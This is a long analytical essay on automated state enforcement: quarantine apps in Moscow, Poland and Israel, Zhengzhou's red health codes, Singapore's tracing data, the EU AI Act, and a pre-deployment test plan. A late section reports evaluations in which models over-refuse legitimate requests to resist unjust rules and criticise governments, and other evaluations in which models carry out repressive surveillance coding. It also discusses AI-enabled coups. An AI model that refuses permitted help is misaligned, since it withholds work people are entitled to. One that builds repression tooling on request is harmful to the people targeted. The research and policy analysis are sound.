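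The State Comptroller of Israel's *Use of Security Service's Tech Capability to Assist with Epidemiological Studies* found that only 3.5% of the contacts located by the Shin Bet later tested positive, rising to 4.6% by September, compared with about 24% of the contacts whom patients named in interviews. The other 96% were not all mistakes, because a person who sat next to a patient but escaped infection was still correctly in quarantine. The comparison is also not quite fair, because interviews turned up many family members, who are the most likely to catch the virus. With relatives and duplicates removed, the Shin Bet's figure rose to 7.3%. Few of the people who got messages ever took a test. Still, the Tool confined far more people than the interviews did for each infection it found.

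Israel's Supreme Court intervened twice. In *Ben Meir v. Prime Minister*, in April 2020, it accepted that the emergency had justified the government's original decision, but held that the tracking could not continue for long without an act of parliament. The Knesset, Israel's parliament, passed one in July. On 1 March 2021, six of seven judges ruled that the government had used its new powers too broadly. They left the law standing, according to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, by Israel's mission in Geneva. But the government had to set clear criteria by 14 March, and after that it could track a patient's contacts only if the patient would not cooperate with an interview or could not remember whom they had met. The 'could not remember' condition comes from ACRI (2021), the civil rights group that brought the case. In November 2021 the government authorised tracking again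 for the Omicron variant, and rights groups went back to court (Saban, 2021, *Israeli rights groups petition Supreme Court over Omicron phone tracking*).

### From gap to coercion

The three systems suggest how a gap in a written rule can end in coercion. The rule concerns something a machine can't observe, such as whether a patient is at home, so the designer uses a proxy. Sometimes the proxy produces no data, and the system treats the missing data as a breach and imposes a penalty before anyone has looked at the case. The appeal comes too late to prevent the harm. Because of the emergency, the courts, legislators and regulators who would normally force a fix are absent or slow.

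| Link | Moscow | Poland | Israel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A proxy stands in for the fact | Yes: selfies and location | Yes: selfies and location | Yes: phone location for close contact |
| Missing data counts as guilt | Yes | No: it prompted a visit | No: people without phones escaped the system |
| The penalty is automatic | Yes | No | In effect: a text ordered people to isolate |
| The appeal is too slow | Yes, and rarely successful | A visit could settle the matter | Yes, though often successful |
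| The emergency weakens outside checks | Yes | Partly | Yes at first; the court restored some |

A proxy does limited harm by itself, as Poland's case shows. Treating missing data as proof of guilt is more dangerous, because an app receives no selfie when a patient is asleep, feverish, in an ambulance or struggling with a frozen screen. Moscow's system was therefore liable to penalise people more the sicker they were, even though patients too ill to answer were the least likely to be out infecting others.

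Israel's tracking had no such step and still confined thousands of people by mistake. Its weakness was that orders took effect at once and a person reviewed them only afterwards, if the recipient could get through on the phone. A system can therefore do serious damage without having all the links. Moscow's system had all of them, and people there found the damage hardest to undo.

### Design or institutions

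By one reasonable definition, these outcomes were authoritarian if the state punished or confined people regardless of what they had done and those people could not hold it to account. Moscow met both conditions. Israel met the first for many people, but it released most of those whose appeals it decided, and its highest court eventually restricted the programme. The Polish app was intrusive, but there is little evidence that it met these conditions.

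One objection is that Moscow's government was already unchecked and would have treated people badly with any software. Luxmoore reports that the city used a network of over 100,000 cameras linked to facial recognition to catch quarantine violators, and that the authorities used new laws against "fake news" to punish criticism of their handling of the virus. Russia's Presidential Human Rights Council urged officials to cancel all the fines, but the mayor's deputy chief of staff, Alexei Nemeryuk, replied that there would be no amnesty because "there's a system for contesting the fines". One official had promised to delete the app's data within ten days of the end of each quarantine, but Nemeryuk later said that the data would stay until the lawsuits were over, according to Meduza's *Moscow's digital permit system to delete personal data only after conclusion* (2020). A government that had to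 fear its courts or its voters would probably have fixed the app or dropped it.

Israel shows that institutions can't be the whole explanation. It had an independent supreme court, a free press and an active parliament, yet it used its security agency, the Shin Bet, to track people. Justice Isaac Amit, quoted by Michigan Public (2021), noted that no other Western democracy had used its "clandestine spy agency" this way. Brookings concludes that a country can move quickly to mass surveillance even where meaningful checks exist. No independent body monitored the Shin Bet's tracking system, known as the Tool. The law let the government authorise tracking for up to 21 days at a time, but Verfassungsblog describes the renewals as effectively automatic. The court dismissed two petitions from the Association for Civil Rights in Israel (ACRI) in the summer of 2020. Even the head of the Shin Bet had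 asked the cabinet not to make his agency resume the tracking.

Israel also allows a comparison of two methods under one government. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz found that phone tracking alone and interviews alone had each identified about 31% of known cases since the start of the pandemic. But from July to early September 2020, tracking alone sent 486,622 people into quarantine, and interviews alone sent 226,027. Because the courts, the laws and the emergency were the same for both groups, the difference must come mostly from the method, although the interviewers' head start with family members accounts for some of it.

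Poland is further evidence that design matters, because its institutions were also flawed. The European Union was then in a long dispute with the Polish government over the independence of Poland's courts. Yet a missed selfie led to a home visit rather than a fine, because someone had chosen to connect the app to a patrol.

Although a system's design largely determines how many innocent people it affects, institutions seem to determine how soon it stops and who gets redress. Israel's ministry accepted most of the objections it received, while Moscow announced the cancellation of fewer than 1% of its fines. Israel also abandoned its nearest equivalent to Moscow's app, a power the government gave the police in March 2020 to use phone locations to check whether people in isolation were at home. The government then had to put this power into a bill, and it let the power lapse in April after four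 critical committee meetings in the Knesset.

Three cases can't prove this division of labour. A government that expects to lose in court may choose a gentler design from the start, so some of the credit given to Poland's patrols may belong to Poland's institutions. But designers can't count on courts to correct a bad system quickly. Israel's court took eight months from the July restart to impose its limits.

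### The public-health case for strictness

Defenders of these systems had a serious argument, because an infected person who goes to a wedding may start an outbreak, while a driver who wrongly escapes a bus lane fine does little harm. Under the threshold formula, if missing a quarantine breach is ten times as bad as a wrongful fine, enforcers should act on any probability of a breach above 9%. Moscow's officials said the app had helped keep the city's death rate as low as 3.8%, according to Privacy International's *Moscow quarantine enforcement app creates enforcement problems*. When Israel's Supreme Court limited the tracking, the deputy health minister, Yoav Kisch, called the decision a "crime against the health of Israeli citizens", according to a Reuters report carried by Lincoln Daily News.

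The death rate is weak evidence because it depends on hospitals, patients' ages and how many mild cases a city finds by testing. The Israeli case is stronger. The State Comptroller found that the Shin Bet had helped to locate almost 30% of confirmed patients. The interviewers were badly overstretched. An investigation works best if a patient's contacts are in quarantine within 24 to 48 hours of the test result, but about 64% of the 76 investigations the Comptroller checked in Jerusalem began only after four or more days. Patients named three to five contacts on average, while the Tool found eleven to twelve. Half a million ultra-Orthodox Israelis had no smartphone, so a voluntary app would have missed them.

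The Tool mattered less as interviewing improved. By December 2020, tracking alone accounted for 7% of the cases Israel detected. The balance between its benefits and harms was therefore much worse in March 2021 than a year earlier. The Supreme Court complained, among other things, that the government had kept renewing the powers without considering such changes.

Strict enforcement can also undermine the cooperation it depends on. Toch reports calls for people to leave their phones at home, and Human Rights Watch warned that Moscow's app might discourage sick people from getting tested. It is unclear how often enforcement had these effects. Toch links the Tool's errors to a collapse of public trust in mid-July 2020, but a second wave of infections was under way at the time. Shortly before the collapse, Brookings had judged that the tracking did not seem to have reduced confidence in the government.

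Moscow's fines are hard to defend even if a missed breach does great harm. The threshold formula applies only if acting on a real breach prevents the harm, and these fines came too late for that. Khublarova's letter was dated 19 days after the alleged breach, though her quarantine lasted 14 days. Alexeyeva and Bystrova discovered their fines only after their quarantine was over. A phone call or a patrol within the hour can send someone home, and it can also clear a patient who was asleep.

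Late fines can still deter people who know about them in advance, but only if staying at home makes a fine less likely, so each wrongful fine weakens the reason to obey. Suppose a patient who goes out has a 90% chance of a 4,000-rouble fine, and one who stays in has a 40% chance because of crashes and missed requests. Going out then costs an extra 2,000 roubles on average, compared with 3,600 if patients who stayed in were never fined.

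The need for speed justifies Israel's decision to send the order before checking the contact, as long as the check follows quickly. Somebody who may be infectious should stay at home while an official checks whether the contact was real. The message could have stated the time and place of the supposed contact, so that a person who had been alone in the flat upstairs could say so. The ministry could also have let an order expire if nobody answered the appeal within a day or two. The Comptroller recommended more precise messages and told the Shin Bet to study successful appeals for faults in the Tool, but by then the Tool had located about half a million contacts.

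## Limiting what the system may be used for and which orders it obeys

The quarantine systems in Moscow, Poland and Israel mostly did harm by mistake. In the Chinese city of Zhengzhou in June 2022, a pandemic system followed its operators' instructions to stop bank customers from protesting. This was purpose drift, the use of an enforcement system for something other than its original purpose. The customers needed limits on what anyone could do with the system, or somebody in the chain of command who refused. More accurate data would not have helped them, because the system was already doing what its operators wanted.

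### Red codes for bank customers

China's health codes appeared as colours on a phone screen. A green code let its holder into shops, offices and stations, while a red one, meant only for people with the coronavirus and their close contacts, kept them out. In April 2022 four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings, and some of those customers set off for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to protest. *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* (Chang and Luo, 2022) reports that several arrived with green codes, which turned red when they scanned in at the main railway station.

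Zhengzhou's discipline authorities found in an inquiry that 1,317 depositors had received red health codes, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. Of these, 446 were already in the city. The other 871 had scanned the city's code from elsewhere and could not travel there.

The depositors exposed the scheme themselves. Two who had travelled with their families told Sixth Tone that only their own codes had changed, which infection would not easily explain. Complaints spread online and then through the national press. One depositor's code turned green again on the day of the heaviest coverage. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that the city announced an investigation that Friday and published the result the following Wednesday.

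The inquiry blamed Feng Xianbin, who ran a department of the city's epidemic control office, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin. They had decided on the red codes "without authorization" and ordered three other people to carry out the decision, including a director responsible for "stability maintenance" and an employee of the city's Big Data Bureau. Feng lost his party title and his job, Zhang was demoted, and the other three received unspecified discipline.

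These were punishments within the Communist Party, not court judgments. The inquiry did not explain how epidemic officials had obtained the names of the banks' customers. The next month, Sixth Tone and Yicai Global's *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* both reported that depositors' codes were turning red again. Yicai Global could not establish why.

After the scandal, a national health official insisted that the codes were only for epidemic control (Zhang, 2022, *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only*). The software evidently did not enforce that limit. If it had required a positive test or a recorded contact before turning a code red, the officials responsible would have had to forge 1,317 medical records. They might still have done it, but it would have taken more people and left more evidence.

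### Singapore changes its law

Singapore's government launched a contact-tracing app, TraceTogether, in March 2020 and promised to use its data only to trace infections. In January 2021, a minister answering a question in parliament said the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The Criminal Procedure Code already let them demand almost any data. Vivian Balakrishnan, the minister who had made the promise, admitted he had not thought of the code at the time and said the police had used the power once, in a murder case. By then, more than three-quarters of residents had the app or a token that did the same job.

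After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February 2021 that let police use the data only to investigate seven categories of serious crime, such as murder, terrorism and kidnapping. Anyone who misused the data faced up to two years in prison.

The law gave people less protection than they were originally promised but more than they had before it passed, and it replaced a minister's assurance with a rule that a court could apply. Officials in Zhengzhou broke a rule about purpose, whereas nobody broke one in Singapore, because the promise had never had legal force and an older law overrode it. A designer who promises the public that a system will serve a single purpose therefore needs a lawyer to look for existing legal powers to obtain the data.

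### Limits a designer can build in

Some limits belong in the software and others in the law that governs it.

| Limit | What it prevents | How a government can undo it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collect less | Misuse of data that nobody holds | Start collecting, though it can't recover the past |
| Separate data stores | Matching one list against another, such as bank customers against health codes | Order the agencies to join them |
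| Two-party approval | One official changing a rule or a record alone | Appoint both approvers |
| Public log of rule changes | Secret changes | Stop publishing, or record a false reason |
| Expiry date | Powers that outlast their justification | Renew them |
| Cap on penalties | A minor breach costing somebody a job or their liberty | Amend the law, or attach new consequences elsewhere |

Collecting less data is the most durable of these limits. Apple and Google designed a contact-tracing method in which phones exchanged random codes and each phone checked for itself whether it had been near an infected person's phone. A health ministry using it did not learn who had met whom, so the police could not get that information from the ministry. The ministry's contact tracers could not get it either, which is why Singapore chose a different design. Deleting data early offers similar protection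 with less loss of usefulness. Once California's cities have destroyed their speed-camera photographs, no later government can search them for a face.

Requiring two people to approve an order gives less protection than it seems to. At least five people from several offices took part in Zhengzhou, so a rule requiring two signatures would not have stopped them. The second approver has to be someone who can refuse without losing their job, such as a judge or an independent regulator.

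A log's reliability depends on copies kept outside the agency. Each entry can include a short digital fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so that altering an old entry breaks every fingerprint after it. Anyone who kept an earlier copy can detect the change. An official can still falsely write "close contact" next to a protester's name, but the log preserves the false entry and its date for investigators.

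An expiry date on a power is almost meaningless if renewal is nearly automatic, as it was for Israel's phone tracking. A power is harder to extend out of habit when a legislature must review figures on its use and vote to renew it before it expires.

A determined national government can undo everything in the table except the lack of past data. The limits still matter because many abuses are committed by lower-level officials who cannot change the law. Feng and Zhang were city employees acting against national policy. A built-in requirement for medical evidence would have obstructed them, even though it would not have obstructed the national leadership.

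### Live facial recognition in the European Union

A limit is also harder to remove when the government it binds did not make it alone. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has, since February 2025, banned the police from using live biometric identification in public places, which mainly means scanning passing faces against a list. There are three exceptions:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
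- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, the country must have passed its own law allowing the practice, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use beforehand. In an emergency the police can start without approval but must apply for it within 24 hours. If they are refused, they must stop and delete the results.

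The police may not scan a crowd for shoplifters. But the ban does not cover number plates or national security work, and the Act treats searches of recorded footage more leniently. It also defines law enforcement mainly in terms of criminal offences, which leaves some doubt about whether the ban applies to a city that uses live recognition to issue administrative fines.

Hungary tested the ban almost immediately. In March 2025 its parliament prohibited events like the Budapest Pride march and allowed the police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended, who could be fined up to 200,000 forints (about €500). Civil rights groups argued that this broke the AI Act. That depends partly on whether matching a photograph soon after it is taken counts as "live". A member state can exploit an unclear word in the Act while its meaning is disputed.

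### Why it matters that people can refuse

In Zhengzhou, five people could keep 1,317 depositors away because software enforced the restrictions. Without it, they would have needed many police officers, any of whom might have refused, delayed or called a journalist.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes this argument more generally. A leader who wants to seize power illegitimately needs soldiers, police and officials to cooperate. Some of them may refuse, and a leader who expects refusals may never give the order. Refusals have also helped defeat coups already under way, as in August 1991, when an elite Soviet unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup soon collapsed. If AI systems did these people's jobs and obeyed whoever controlled them, a handful of people could do what used to require thousands.

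The argument holds even though people usually obey, as long as they occasionally refuse and a leader can't predict when. None of the three subordinates in Zhengzhou is known to have objected, and officials elsewhere have carried out far worse orders. The argument applies much more to a system that can confine people or pick out protesters than to a speed camera, because the police who enforced speed limits before cameras rarely received an order worth refusing.

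### AI agents that follow the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the ability to refuse orders into AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer much as an employee would. A law-following agent is loyal to its user but refuses illegal orders, whereas an "AI henchman" obeys the law only when breaking it would get its user into trouble.

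They are most confident about government work, because punishment after the event is least effective there. In one example, a prison warden forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. Under American law, the prisoner can sue a human warden, and the state will probably pay. If the warden is an AI, nobody can sue it. The medical staff are not liable because they were deceived, and the state itself may be immune, so the prisoner may have no remedy for the same injury.

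They therefore propose requiring government agencies to show that an agent follows the law before deploying it in a sensitive role. Congress could also make any official act by an untested agent void. They rank constitutional and central criminal law far above rules on jaywalking, and don't demand perfect obedience to every statute.

O'Keefe and his co-authors choose the law over the developer's idea of right and wrong because developers are a tiny and unrepresentative group, while elected legislatures make laws and courts settle disputes about them. They still leave room for other constraints, and AI companies have written some. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models borrows the cooperation argument directly. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that illegitimate seizures of power have needed, and to refuse to help, even if the request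 comes from Anthropic. Claude is to judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether the power remains subject to checks such as courts and elections, and whether those involved are acting openly.

### Orders that are lawful but unjust

The cases in this section show how far obedience to law would go as a safeguard.

| Order | Lawful? | What a law-following system would do |
| --- | --- | --- |
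| Turn depositors' codes red | No, the officials lacked authority | Refuse, if it could tell that they were not infected |
| Give the Singapore police contact data, before the 2021 law | Yes | Hand it over |
| Identify people at a banned march in Hungary | Yes in national law, disputed in EU law | Depends on which law it puts first |

Requiring an AI system to refuse illegal orders offers little protection against a government that writes its own laws, because that government can make almost any order legal. The system will then carry out the order more faithfully than human officials would. O'Keefe and his co-authors list this problem among their open questions, writing that in an autocracy a law-following agent "may promote rule by law".

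Chinese rules for AI services already require companies to restrict content that threatens state power or social stability. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models identical political requests set in China, another country or an invented place. The Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the setting was China, so a depositor asking one for help in organising a gathering in Zhengzhou would have been more likely to be refused than somebody planning the same gathering in Paris. Whether a request would help people organise affected these models' refusals more than whether it criticised the government, and they were more likely to refuse even peaceful mobilisation in the government's favour. The researchers can't say whether regulation, training data or company policy caused this.

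Democracies face a milder version of the problem. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that critics likened law-following AI to perfect enforcement. A rigidly law-abiding system could also prevent mercy by refusing to cancel a harsh fine when the statute gives no ground for doing so.

One reply is to require the agent to follow constitutional rights and human rights treaties, and to put them above other laws. That would help with some unjust statutes, as long as the courts that interpret those rights are independent. The worst cases need limits from outside the law, which is the argument for developers' rules like Anthropic's, though those rules have legitimacy problems of their own.

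### Whether current models refuse

Several tests in 2026 measured how models behave. For *The Dictatorship Eval*, Hall wrote 138 scenarios based on the methods of historical authoritarians, such as building a surveillance system to find dissidents, and gave them to five models in March. The scenarios had six levels of difficulty, from a blunt request to a routine programming task on software with a repressive purpose.

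Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%. Claude and GPT-5.4 also resisted when the request was spread over several messages.

In the programming jobs these differences almost disappeared, because all five models complied nearly every time, even though the code clearly stated its purpose. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without questioning what the database was for, and it improved a system for flagging criticism of government officials. Claude declined to improve code for identifying and disrupting political dissidents, but Hall describes this as a very rare refusal.

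This is the more worrying result for automated enforcement, since a real order would probably look like the programming job. To suppress a protest in Zhengzhou, officials only needed a computer to change the status of some identity numbers. An agent that receives only a list of numbers and the word "red" has no reason to object.

Hall used other AI models to score the answers and had not yet checked the scores against human judgments. Newer models do better. According to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic has adopted the test under the name "Undermining liberal democracy", and Claude Opus 4.8 scored better on it. Some of that gain could come from familiarity with the scenarios, which are public, and Hall wants future ones kept secret.

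A second experiment, *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), took the citizen's perspective, using 1,290 requests written for the study that asked for help getting round a rule. In most of them the rule was plainly indefensible, for example because the authority had no right to make it, enforced it selectively or allowed no appeal. In one, a journalist living under censorship asked for help. The rest involved fair rules, for comparison.

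| | Share of responses that helped |
| --- | --- |
| Fair rule | 4.2% |
| Indefensible rule | 24.6% |
| Indefensible rule, Grok 4 | 58.0% |
| Fair rule, Grok 4 | 33.5% |

Across 18 versions of seven model families, models declined three-quarters of requests about bad rules. Risky information explains only part of this, because they still declined about 60% of the requests that needed none. In more than half of the refusals, the model discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined. Grok was more helpful mainly because it was more permissive in general.

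A chatbot that refuses to help someone break a rule is not necessarily siding with an oppressor. It may reasonably prefer that the person file a complaint or consult a lawyer, and the researchers deliberately wrote requests that neither would satisfy. The result also doesn't show that the same model would agree to enforce the rule. Still, it is worrying alongside Hall's result. Philosophy of Computing's *Blind Refusal* (2026) compares the two and describes models as inclined to act on authoritarian directives and disinclined to help people resist them.

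The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that ten commercial models refused 14% of requests for material criticising governments in permissive countries and 34% of requests for material criticising those in restrictive countries, although the test ran mostly on servers in the United States. A refusal therefore protects the public only if the model refuses the right people.

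Asking a model for its opinions cannot replace these tests. *AuAu* (2026) gave 17 models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure authoritarian attitudes, and all of them agreed with a substantial share of the statements. Authoritarian views appeared much less often in the models' responses to realistic tasks.

A designer can give an enforcement agent more information than Hall's programming jobs did. The designer could require each order to state its purpose and legal basis and link to the evidence, such as a test result for every red code. The agent would refuse an order when these were missing or didn't match. An official could still lie, but would have to do so in writing. Before launch, the agency could test for this misuse by having somebody play an official who lies in an order.

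### Who answers for a refusal

If a machine can refuse a government's orders, whoever trained it gains some power over the government. In early 2026 Anthropic would not drop its limits on the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, called this an attempt to "seize veto power" over military decisions. Hall states the complaint more generally, saying that voters can remove a government but not a company that decides which requests are acceptable. The model also can't always determine whether "citizen engagement scoring" refers to repression or to a survey about libraries.

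The complaint is strong against a system that blocks an order in secret or sabotages it, but much weaker against one that declines openly, identifies the rule it is applying, and returns the task to a person. When a system declines this way, the government loses only the machine's help. If the order is lawful, an official can carry it out by hand and sign for it, as officials did before automation, and a court can hold that official responsible. Similarly, Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to act as a conscientious objector but not to deceive or sabotage the people who oversee it.

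This answer works only while the agency keeps enough staff to do the job. An agency that has dismissed its inspectors can't take the work back, so a refusal really is a veto. A refusal can also lead to a death, for example if the order was to find an abducted child. The EU's procedure for urgent face searches suggests a compromise in which a named official can override the refusal immediately but must justify the override to a judge within 24 hours.

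The people most likely to abuse such a system may not need overrides. A government can choose a more obedient model, or download one with open weights and train it to stop refusing. Hall concedes that the head of an AI company or a powerful official will always be able to get around a model's guardrails, and argues that restraints on them must come from outside the model. For a public enforcement system, that means giving a court or regulator the right to inspect which model is running and who last changed its instructions.

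## Testing before deployment

An agency can test most of its safeguards before it fines anybody. A lawyer may be able to close a gap in the rule in an hour before launch, but fixing the same gap two years later can require refunds, restored licences and a search for everyone affected. The order of the tests also matters, because measuring how accurately a camera detects offences is of little use while two programmers would still count those offences differently.

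### A test plan in eight steps

| Step | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Independent teams code the same rule | Gaps in the wording | Assumptions that all the teams share |
| 2. Replay of past cases | Disagreements with human judgment | Cases that officials never recorded |
| 3. Constructed boundary cases | Faults at limits, dates and exceptions | Situations nobody thought of |
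| 4. Error rates by group and condition | Errors that fall mainly on some people | Groups too small to measure |
| 5. Shadow running | The number of penalties; faults on real streets | How people react |
| 6. Warning-only period | Errors that only the recipient can spot | Errors that people don't bother to report |
| 7. Timed rehearsal of notice and appeal | Confusing letters, delays, overloaded staff | People who would give up in real life |
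| 8. Misuse rehearsal | Missing limits on the operators | Orders from people who can change the law |

The first step is to repeat, on a small scale, the experiment in which 52 programmers automated enforcement of the same speed limit and their programs issued anywhere from no tickets to hundreds. Two or three teams get the same legal text and the same few thousand driving records, and write their programs without consulting each other. Wherever the outputs differ, someone with the authority to make the rule decides which answer is right, and the drafter amends the text. The teams repeat this until their outputs match. AI coding agents can serve as extra teams at little cost, although several copies of one model may misread the text in the same way.

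In the second step, the agency runs the program on cases that officials have already decided. When the two disagree, the officials may be wrong. In Florida, officers recorded false speeds as a favour, so an accurate camera would appear to be wrong in thousands of cases. A panel should therefore judge each mismatch without knowing which verdict came from the software. Old files also cover only the people whom officials chose to stop, so the agency has to add ordinary traffic to the test. Queensland makes a similar comparison while its phone and seatbelt cameras are in use. The Queensland Audit Office reports that the transport department audits the software every week to see whether its results match human assessments.

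In the third step, testers build cases around the points where programs tend to fail, starting with a list of past failures. Someone with legal authority writes down the correct outcome for each case before anyone runs the test.

| Constructed case | Right outcome | Who got it wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A word on a pedestrian's sweater resembles a number plate | No fine | Bath |
| A car is 10 mph over the limit, and fines start at 11 | No fine | A town in Ohio |
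| A passenger's missing seatbelt follows an earlier offence by the driver | The points that a lawyer has worked out | Queensland |
| A car blocks a bus lane on the last day of the warning period | A warning | New York |
| A sleeping patient misses a request for a selfie | A phone call or a visit | Moscow |

Most of these cases are data files or photographs, so testers can rerun them all after every software update. Testers should add a case whenever a wrongful penalty reveals a new kind of mistake.

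### Errors by group and condition

An average error rate can hide the fact that a camera works well by day but badly at night. In Athens, the software missed seatbelts against dark shirts, an error that would more often affect people who wear dark uniforms to work. The agency should therefore measure errors separately for each condition and each group of people.

Testing also requires deciding what to measure. Suppose a seatbelt camera catches every unbelted driver but wrongly flags 0.1% of belted ones, and 100,000 belted drivers pass it in each of two districts.

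| | District A | District B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belted drivers wrongly flagged | 100 | 100 |
| Unbelted drivers flagged | 2,000 | 200 |
| Precision | 95% | 67% |

A belted driver is equally likely to be wrongly flagged in districts A and B. But a third of the flags in district B are wrong, a larger share than in district A, because fewer drivers in B break the rule. Reviewers who have learned to trust the flags in district A would approve too many in district B. The agency needs to know both the share of innocent people it flags and the share of flags that are right.

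Testing for differences by ethnicity or disability is harder, because the agency often has no such data and shouldn't collect it casually. In 2026 the European Union added Article 4a to its AI Act, which allows the use of sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. The tester must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The tester must also restrict access to the data, share it with nobody else, and delete it once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Article 4a permits agencies that use AI systems to do this testing but does not require it.

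### Shadow running, warnings and a trial appeal

Shadow running means running the system on real cases without issuing penalties. Fresno could have done it cheaply with its smart meters. The city would have seen how many more households it was about to fine and realized that its phone lines would need more staff.

The system must be physically unable to send a penalty during the test run, for instance because it has no connection to the printer or the payment system. Switching penalties off in the settings is not enough, as New York found when its bus cameras issued tickets during the warning period. The agency should also delete the images soon after the run, because they show people it never intended to penalise.

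A warning-only period can show how people will respond to the system, which a shadow run can't do because people don't know about it. Recipients may report facts that no agency record contains, such as a sign hidden behind a tree or a car they sold last month. But because a warning carries no fine, they have little reason to complain, so silence is weak evidence that the warnings were right. The agency could phone 300 randomly chosen recipients and ask them whether the warning was correct and what it meant. It should start issuing fines only after the system has passed its tests, even if that is later than the date it announced.

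In a timed rehearsal, volunteers receive realistic notices through the real post, some with planted errors, and try to get them cancelled. The volunteers should include people without internet access, people who read the language poorly, and someone who is away for two weeks when the notice arrives. Testers record how long each notice takes to arrive, how long the volunteer takes to find the evidence, and how many days pass before the decision and then the refund.

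Agencies should also test whether they have enough staff to handle appeals. If an agency expects to issue 2,000 fines a week, with a tenth appealed and each appeal taking half an hour, it needs 100 hours of staff time a week, or about three people. Given Fresno's backlog of complaints, it would be prudent to submit several times the expected number of appeals during one week of the rehearsal.

### Rehearsing misuse

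All of these tests are designed for operators who want the system to work as intended. In a misuse rehearsal, testers play operators who try to misuse it. They use real staff logins, but on a separate copy of the system that holds only records of invented people, so nobody is harmed.

| What the tester tries | What should stop it | Who should be alerted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Widens a bus-lane rule to cover the next lane | The system rejects a rule without a matching legal order | The body that makes the rule |
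| Lowers the threshold from 95% to 70% to raise revenue | A second approver outside the agency | The regulator |
| Uploads a list of protesters' number plates for extra checks | The system accepts no list of people without a court order | A judge |
| Switches off the log | The system stops issuing penalties | Whoever holds the outside copies of the log |

For each attempt, the testers record whether it worked, which safeguard stopped it if it didn't, who got the alert, how long the alert took to arrive, and what that person did next. If the alert goes only to the official who gave the order, the safeguard has failed. A second round should let testers collude, as the officials in Zhengzhou did, with one tester changing the threshold and another approving the change.

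*Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report to the US government's advisory body on administrative procedure, recommends presuming that a system will spread beyond its originally approved uses. Testers should therefore try sympathetic requests as well as malicious ones. A detective who wants a month of camera records to find a missing child is harder to refuse than an official who wants them to track a list of protesters. If the detective has no lawful way to get the records in an emergency, staff will probably invent an unlawful one, and others will use it later.

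A rehearsal can test whether a safeguard works and the alert arrives, but not whether a frightened employee would defy a real superior. If everyone at the regulator knows the date, the results will make the regulator look better prepared than it is, so only one or two people there should know.

### How many cases to check

Suppose a share p of all cases are wrong. The chance that n random cases contain no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean sample, set this chance to 5%:

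(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. The table applies it to an agency that issues 100,000 penalties a year.

| Random penalties checked, no errors found | Error rate could be as high as | Wrongful penalties a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

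Testers can easily mistake a sample with no errors for proof that the error rate is zero. Karanicolas recounts a similar mistake by America's nuclear regulator, which assumed that certain wastes would not affect the environment because they would be stored in a sealed repository. The regulator later acknowledged that the risk of a leak was unknown rather than zero, but in effect still treated it as zero. Fractures were then discovered in the bedrock of a proposed disposal site.

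The formula also shows how many cases it takes to catch a rare fault. The UK government told Parliament that England's variable speed cameras had wrongly activated about 2,650 times in roughly 6 million activations since 2021. That is one in about 2,260. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, testers would have had to check three times that number, or about 6,800 activations. (The number of people wrongly penalised is lower, because not every activation leads to enforcement, as National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) points out.)

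A small pilot would probably not have been enough to reveal the fault, which affected 154 cameras over four years. On average, each camera recorded about 2,400 activations in three months, including about one error. A three-month trial of one camera would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of containing no errors. If an error did occur, the tester could have recognised it only by comparing the camera's record with a separate record of what the sign showed, because the speed and the limit in the camera's own data would have looked consistent.

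Testing the speed cameras just after the limit changed would have exposed their fault far sooner than testing at random times. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* reports that the cameras could lag about ten seconds behind the signs, so a driver saw 60 mph while the camera was still enforcing 40. Suppose a limit rises from 40 to 60 twelve times a day and the camera lags every time. The camera then enforces the wrong limit for 120 seconds a day, so a test car that passes at a random time has a one-in-720 chance of passing during one of those lags. A test car that passes at 55 mph just after a change will reveal the fault on its first run.

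Timing test passes to follow a change still helps when the fault is intermittent, as this one was. If the lag followed only one change in 20, testers would need about 43,000 passes at random times for a 95% chance of finding it, but only 59 if they timed each pass to follow a change. They might not need a car, since an engineer could trigger the changes at night and compare the clocks of the sign and the camera.

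The same reasoning applies to any moment when two parts of a system must register the same change, such as the start of school hours, the end of a warning period, or the night the clocks change. It also applies to upgrades, since the British minister said the camera fault dated from one. Random checks are still necessary because nobody can target a fault they haven't imagined, and because targeted tests don't measure the overall error rate.

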